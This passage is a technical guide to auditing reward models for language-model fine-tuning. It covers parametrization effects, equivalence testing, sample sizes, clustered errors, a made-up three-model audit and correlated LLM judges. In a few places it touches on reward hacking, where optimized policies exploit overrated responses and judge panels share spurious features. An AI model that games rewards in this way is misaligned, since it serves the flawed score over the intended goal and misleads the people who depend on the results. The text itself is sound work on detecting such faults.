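One remedy is to fit a calibration slope for each model on unperturbed held-out picks and use the same slope before and after the change. Another is to compute the effect size from the gaps themselves, as the mean change divided by its standard deviation. In the example, the gaps shrink by an average of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1.25 for the first model, and by an average of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the second, so the effect size is 0.6 for both. For best-of-n selection, counting how many pairs change order is simpler.

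### Two parametrizations that generalize differently

An explicit reward model scores a response by applying a linear last layer to a language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model uses DPO's implicit reward, described in the previous section. A flexible enough language model can express any reward in the implicit form, up to a per-prompt shift, so the choice between the two may look like a harmless reparametrization.

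*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses how explicit and implicit reward models learn from a preference pair when their internal representations are held fixed. Training an explicit model on a pair raises another response's score if that response's representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share, so raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning.

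The difference is clearest for one-token responses. The language model has a separate set of output weights for each token, and training on a pair changes only the weights of the chosen and rejected tokens. The odds between two tokens that never appear in training therefore stay the same. The implicit model gives them equal rewards, so its accuracy on them is exactly 50% however long training lasts. The explicit model can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good tokens from bad ones.

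In a controlled experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement. Both kinds had 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, meaning that they nearly always reversed the preference.

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds each. The table gives average accuracies.

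| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in other wordings | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fourth and fifth rows show that testing only on held-out data from the same source can mislead auditors. Explicit and implicit reward models were indistinguishable on such data, but the implicit models were close to chance once the wording changed. The explicit form isn't always better, since the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code.

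The researchers also tested the idea that implicit models struggle because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new networks, slightly more accurate than the explicit ones, even though they couldn't generate a single correct route.

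"Harmless" can describe the difference between two finished reward functions, but not a choice of parametrization made before training, because many functions fit the same comparisons and the parametrization influences which one training finds. Developers who train with a different parametrization get a new reward model, so an auditor should repeat the checks.

### An order for the checks

Perturbed inputs are a sensible place to start, because most perturbations need no new labels and no training. The auditor can then test new domains, which requires labelled comparisons on subjects that are missing from the training data but likely to come up in use.

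The choice of domain matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports fine-tuning the same language model with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the resulting policies' performance, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. Prompts also matter. In the experiments of *RewardBench 2*, results dropped significantly when the policy and the reward model were trained on different prompts.

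The most direct check is to optimize a policy and collect fresh labels on its outputs. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this for mathematics, where an answer key provides the labels. Their reward is the probability that an answer is correct, as estimated by a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. They did not use the answer key in this training, but they graded all 25,600 sampled answers against it.

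The reward's probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 14.1 points for a judge based on the same underlying model, which read the probability from the next token. The gap between reward and correctness stayed stable during training, and accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% from training on the answer key itself. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so the gain came from the reward, not just the training procedure.

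On problems that the language model mostly failed at the start, the reward was overconfident, giving an average probability of 28% to answers that were right 17% of the time. An auditor could detect a gap of this size with about 120 labelled answers to different problems, at 80% power and the 5% significance level, so this check can be practical even when experts must label the answers.

When there is no answer key, raters can compare responses from before and after optimization without knowing which is which. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a small comparison of this kind, in which non-expert raters preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. By majority vote, four language-model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. A win rate shows whether the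 policy improved, but the auditor can learn more by comparing it with the reward model's prediction. If the model predicts that the new response wins 90% of the time and raters choose it 60% of the time, the reward model is overrating the new responses. The auditor can then use the residual tests described earlier to look for a pattern in these pairs.

The auditor should sample responses at several points during training. Labeling only the final policy's outputs would miss good responses that the reward model underrates, because the policy has learned to avoid them. The sample should also include the responses with the highest scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends tracking examples with unusually high reward but weak independent support.

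Retraining the reward model shows where its scores are least certain. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data differed by more than constant offsets, even though only their final layers were trained separately, on top of a shared frozen language model. Benchmark averages can hide such differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a spread across five random seeds of about 0.011 in the overall RewardBench 2 score but 0.072 in its Ties category. The auditor should remove the harmless differences between reward models before measuring disagreement.

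*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measures how well disagreement among reward models predicts errors. Five models trained on separate sets of prompts judged 37,614 new comparisons. Where they agreed most, their average prediction was right 92.0% of the time, and where they agreed least, 59.4%. A randomly chosen error had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which optimized outputs to label first, but it is too weak a signal to replace the labels, since 8% of the predictions were wrong even where the models agreed most.

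## Reaching a verdict from the results

The checks in the previous sections lead to one of three verdicts. A reward model is *harmlessly different* if the results show that any error left after harmless transformations is too small to matter for the intended use. It is *misspecified* if at least one result shows an error large enough to matter that no harmless transformation removes. If the results show neither, the verdict is *undetermined*.

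*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses three similar outcomes to decide whether an AI agent should adopt an update it has written for itself. The agent keeps its current version after either a rejection or an inconclusive result, but the paper recommends logging the two separately because the difference matters for later development. The same distinction is useful for reward models, since a misspecified model needs repair and an undetermined one needs another measurement.

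### Why passing a test doesn't clear a model

A test can fail to find an error because the sample is too small. To detect an error of size d in a group with predicted probability p, with 80% power at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

comparisons. For a 3-point error in a group predicted at 70%, this gives about 1,830. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same kind of formula to compare two language models and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions under typical assumptions.

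With only 500 comparisons, the chance of detecting the 3-point error is about 31%, so more than two thirds of models with this fault would pass. The subgroup test by Feng and colleagues has the same limitation, even though it includes a tolerance, so it can support rejecting a model but not accepting one.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million comparisons, an error of 0.2 percentage points gives z = 4.4, which is highly significant, but a rate of 69.8% instead of 70% may make no practical difference. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up trial of a reading app. A gain of 0.30 standard deviations with 100 pupils per group and a gain of 0.03 with 10,000 per group both have a p-value of 0.034. The school district had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 wouldn't justify the cost, so the larger trial shows that the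 app isn't worth buying.

### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first fixes a tolerable error Δ. The null hypothesis is that the true error is at least Δ in either direction. The auditor clears the model on this check only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against errors above Δ and one against errors below −Δ. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the error lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the two tests need no correction, because the error can't be too high and too low at once.

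If the whole interval lies beyond Δ, the error is too large. If the interval crosses Δ, the result is undetermined. The table shows made-up results for groups predicted at 70%, with a tolerance of 3 points.

| Comparisons | Observed error | p-value for "no error" | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 point | 0.63 | −2.4 to 4.4 | Undetermined |
| 5,000 | 1 point | 0.12 | −0.1 to 2.1 | Within tolerance |
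| 5,000 | 5 points | Below 0.001 | 3.9 to 6.1 | Beyond tolerance |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 0.00001 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Within tolerance |

An ordinary test would pass the first row and reject the last. Clearing a model also often takes more data than is available. For an 80% chance of clearing this group, the auditor needs about 2,000 comparisons if the true error is zero and about 3,250 if it is 1 point.

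An estimate above the tolerance isn't enough to fail a model. Under the rule Zang and colleagues use, a model whose true effect equals the tolerance will fail about half the time, however large the sample.

### Setting the tolerance from behaviour

Patra and Jha advise choosing the tolerance on practical grounds before seeing the data. For a reward model, that means basing it on how much the trained system's behaviour would change.

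*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) states the tolerance as regret. A policy passes if, from every starting state, it earns at most ε less of the human's reward than the best policy would. The paper also sets separate limits on the chance of passing a bad policy and the chance of failing a good one. An auditor could do the same, since clearing a bad reward model is usually worse than having to measure a good one again.

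**KL-regularized fine-tuning** divides every score error by β. Suppose raters consider a longer and a shorter response equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one higher by b after its scores are multiplied by the calibration slope. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the log-odds of the longer one over the shorter one after training are b/β. Developers who accept a shift from 50% to 55%, which is 0.20 in log-odds, can therefore tolerate an error of up to 0.20β.

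With β = 1, the tolerance is 0.20, and about 1,000 comparisons with predictions near 70% would probably be enough to certify an error-free model. With β = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.02, and the auditor needs about 100,000. Weak regularization therefore makes a reward model both riskier to optimize and harder to certify.

The auditor can estimate such shifts without training a policy. Shapira and colleagues show that training amplifies a behaviour when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses. Weighting each sampled response by exp(r/β) estimates how common the behaviour will be after training. The auditor can then repeat the estimate with corrected scores to see how much the error matters. If β is small, a few responses carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

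For **best-of-n selection**, the auditor can count the share of choices that change when the correction is applied to the scores. The auditor doesn't need to limit errors in the size of the gaps between scores, because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection. The share of changed choices depends heavily on n. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that nearly half of the choices at n = 64 come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% can therefore affect at most 47% of choices at n = 64, compared with 8% at n = 8 and 92% at n = 256.

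In one experiment, a reward model scored mathematics answers without seeing the questions. The share of correct best-of-n choices peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. There is also a proof that a finite pool of responses cannot certify values of n larger than the number of responses in it, so a verdict for best-of-n should state the largest n it covers.

For a robot or another system that acts over many steps, the auditor can rank a fixed set of policies under the learned and the corrected reward, then count the pairs that change order. A flip between nearly equal options loses little corrected reward, so the auditor should report the average loss as well as the number of flips.

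*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that when nobody can justify a particular tolerance, the analyst should report the smallest margin for which the data show equivalence. For the 500 comparisons above, that margin is 4.4 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins, but treats them only as bounds on what the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. In an audit, reporting the bound lets developers with different tolerances use the same results, but reaching a verdict requires comparing it with a tolerance that doesn't depend on those results. The statistical guarantee no longer holds if the auditor computes margins at several confidence levels and picks the most convenient. E-values, a measure of evidence that allows such choices, avoid this problem.

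### Many tests and repeated looks

How to handle multiple tests depends on whether the auditor is clearing a model or rejecting it. An auditor who clears a model only when it passes every equivalence test doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. A theorem in *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) implies that the chance of wrongly clearing a model stays at or below 5%, because a bad model has at least one error beyond tolerance and would have to pass the test for that error.

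Requiring every check to pass lowers power. If ten independent checks each have an 80% chance of clearing a sound model, all ten will clear it only 11% of the time. In the earlier example, the auditor needs about 3,600 comparisons per group, instead of 2,000, to raise that overall chance to 80%.

If one failed check is enough to reject a model, a correction for multiple testing is essential. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a sound model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method compares the smallest of L p-values with 0.05/L, the next with 0.05/(L − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. For the ten p-values in the previous section's example, it rejects one hypothesis, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method rejects three. Holm's method seems better for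 a verdict, because a single false alarm would make the verdict wrong, and Benjamini–Hochberg is better for listing faults to investigate. The correction has to include every test the auditor ran, not just those in the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, builds this in.

Collecting more labels until the result looks right also inflates the false-positive rate. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked for p < 0.05 up to 100 times, stopping at the first significant result, got false positives in 37.6% of studies. An auditor who expects to need more data should plan the extra checks in advance with stricter thresholds, or use an e-value method designed for continuous monitoring. The e-value method Patra and Jha simulated had a false-positive rate of 2.2%.

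### Repeated prompts and busy annotators

All the sample sizes so far assume independent comparisons. If each annotator labels m pairs and the errors on one annotator's labels have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose each annotator labels 100 pairs and ρ is only 0.03. The factor is about 4, so the number of comparisons needed rises from 1,830 to about 7,300. However many pairs one annotator labels, they never count for more than 1/0.03, or about 33, independent labels, so recruiting more annotators helps more than giving the same ones more work.

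Repeated prompts have the same effect. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, standard errors that allowed for this grouping were three times as large as the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Standard errors that small would raise the false-alarm rate of a 5% test to between 24 and 43%. They would also make confidence intervals too narrow, which would lead evaluators to clear models that should stay undetermined.

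Comparisons often share both prompts and annotators. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven annotators judge the same pairs of stories and fitted

log-odds of a vote = average preference + effect of the pair + effect of the annotator,

where the two effects vary randomly. Resampling whole annotators gave results that agreed with this model, but resampling only pairs made the intervals too narrow. An auditor of a reward model can add the score gap and features such as length to the same formula.

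### From results to a verdict

The table assumes that the auditor set the use, the harmless transformations and the tolerances beforehand. It combines results from the earlier sections, and its verdicts are inferred from them.

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| All errors within tolerance on held-out and optimized outputs, with labels from people the designers trust | Different only harmlessly | None |
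| The same, except for a calibration slope far from 1 | Different only harmlessly if the use allows rescaling | None, but adjust β |
| An error clearly beyond tolerance that no harmless transformation removes | Misspecified | None for the verdict |
| Majorities that form a cycle beyond chance, where majorities express the designers' intent | Misspecified | None for the verdict |
| An interval that crosses the tolerance | Undetermined | More comparisons of the same kind, with the number planned in advance |
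| Good results on held-out data, no labels on optimized outputs | Undetermined | Labels on outputs from a trial policy |
| Good results everywhere, but only from raters who may share a bias | Undetermined | Expert labels, or the same content in two formats |
| Rewards that fit the feedback equally well but lead to different behaviour | Undetermined, whatever the tests show | Feedback from a second environment, or outside information about the reward |
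| Lower confidence after a rewrite that may have changed the content | Undetermined | Human comparisons of original and rewritten pairs |
| Two reward models further apart than retraining explains | Undetermined for each | Labels on the responses where they differ most |

A clear failure outweighs any number of passes, so an auditor who finds one on held-out data can stop before paying for labels on optimized outputs.

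### An audit of three reward models

In this made-up audit, developers want to use one of three reward models for KL-regularized fine-tuning. They can retune β, so the harmless transformations are per-prompt shifts and one positive scaling for all prompts. They plan to use β = 1 for calibrated scores and accept a shift from 50% to 55% between equally good responses, which sets the tolerance at 0.20 in log-odds. Before seeing any results, the auditor names length and formatting as the features to test. Their errors can add up, so the tolerance applies to their combined effect.

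For each model, the auditor fits a slope and both features to about 2,000 held-out comparisons. Standard errors, in brackets, account for repeated prompts and annotators.

| | Slope | Length term | Formatting term | Expert labels on optimized outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.60 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.05) | Within tolerance | Different only harmlessly, once β is adjusted |
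| Model 2 | 1.06 (0.06) | −0.49 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.05) | Not collected | Misspecified |
| Model 3 | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.05) | −0.02 (0.05) | Not collected | Undetermined |

**Model 1** has the same slope of 1.6 for all prompts, so the developers can correct the scale by using β = 1/1.6 = 0.625 with the raw scores. The slope is uncertain by about 8% in either direction, which would change a probability of 73% by less than 2 percentage points.

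The auditor then checks for errors that rescaling can't fix. For a pair that differs in both features, the largest combined correction is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.07 if the two estimates are independent. The 90% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.15, inside the tolerance. A general search for badly calibrated groups finds nothing either. That result is useful only if the auditor knows which faults the search could have found, so the auditor also runs the search on simulated votes with faults built in.

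Finally, the developers train a trial policy with β = 0.625, and experts compare its responses with the reference model's. The calibrated reward model predicts that the trial policy's response wins 68% of the time, and the experts choose it 67% of the time. The overestimate is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5 points and a 90% interval of −1.5 to 3.5 points. The tolerance of 0.20 in log-odds is about 4 points at this win rate, so the result passes. The feature terms are also within tolerance on these outputs, so the auditor clears the reward model for this use and this β.

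Model 2's length term is 9.8 standard errors from zero. It must also clearly exceed the tolerance, and it does, by 0.29, or 5.8 standard errors. The result would remain significant after correction for dozens of tests. Even if the true standard error were twice the auditor's estimate, the excess would still be 2.9 standard errors.

As in the earlier length example, no per-prompt shift or rescaling removes the error. With β = 1, training would give the longer of two equally good responses a probability of 62%. Raising β to 2.45 would reduce that to 55%, but it would also weaken the reward's other effects, so a response that should win 73% of the time on quality would win only 60% of the time.

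If the error comes from the raters' default bias rather than the reward model, the verdict doesn't change, but the developers need a different fix. If they subtract the length error from the scores, the result is a new reward model, and they need fresh comparisons to audit it.

**Model 3** has the best held-out results of the three, but its verdict is undetermined. Optimization could favour responses too rare to appear in the held-out sample, and nobody has labelled any outputs from a policy trained on this model. The next step is to train a trial policy on it and label the outputs. With a tolerance of 4 points and predictions near 70%, about 1,100 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of clearing the model on its average prediction if that average has no error.

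If expert labels are too expensive, a language model can judge most of the outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to certify a low failure rate with an imperfect judge. The analyst estimates the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled sample and uses them to adjust the pass threshold. For example, suppose developers can tolerate bad responses 10% of the time, and the judge flags 80% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. If exactly 10% of responses were bad, the judge would flag 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of all responses. The share it actually flags has to be far enough below 12.5% to allow for sampling error, including the uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. The human-labelled sample should come from the optimized policy, because the judge's error rates may be different on other outputs.

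### Common mistakes

An auditor who adjusts the harmless class after seeing the results can classify almost any error as harmless. In the earlier length example, where every prediction was 70%, separate slopes for longer and shorter favourites fitted the data perfectly. An auditor who saw this and then declared separate scales harmless would clear the model, although only a single scale shared by all prompts is harmless under KL-regularized fine-tuning. Choosing the tolerance afterwards has the same effect. In their training experiment, Zang and colleagues set the margin at the largest effect that was not significant among the ten models. That may be acceptable for describing a group of models, but such a margin depends on sample size, not on what the developers can tolerate.

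Reusing training pairs hides errors because the reward model has already fitted those labels. Pairs used to select a model can also hide errors, even if the model never trained on them. If developers compare 20 equally good versions on a test set where each accuracy has an independent error of 1 point, the winner's accuracy will look about 1.9 points too high on average. Gui and colleagues avoid this by using one half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether the limit helps.

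**Agreement between similar models** is weak confirmation of a verdict on Model 3. It is easy to ask several language models to judge its outputs, but when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened 42% of the time on one set of benchmark results, compared with 13% expected by chance, and that more accurate models shared more errors.

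Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar result, in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two, and warns that all members of a panel may respond to the same spurious feature.

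When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons between two sets of responses were significant only because of the extra votes. An auditor should therefore average the judges' votes on each pair and count the pair once. This corrects the sample size but doesn't remove a bias all the judges share, so the auditor still needs some expert labels to measure that bias.
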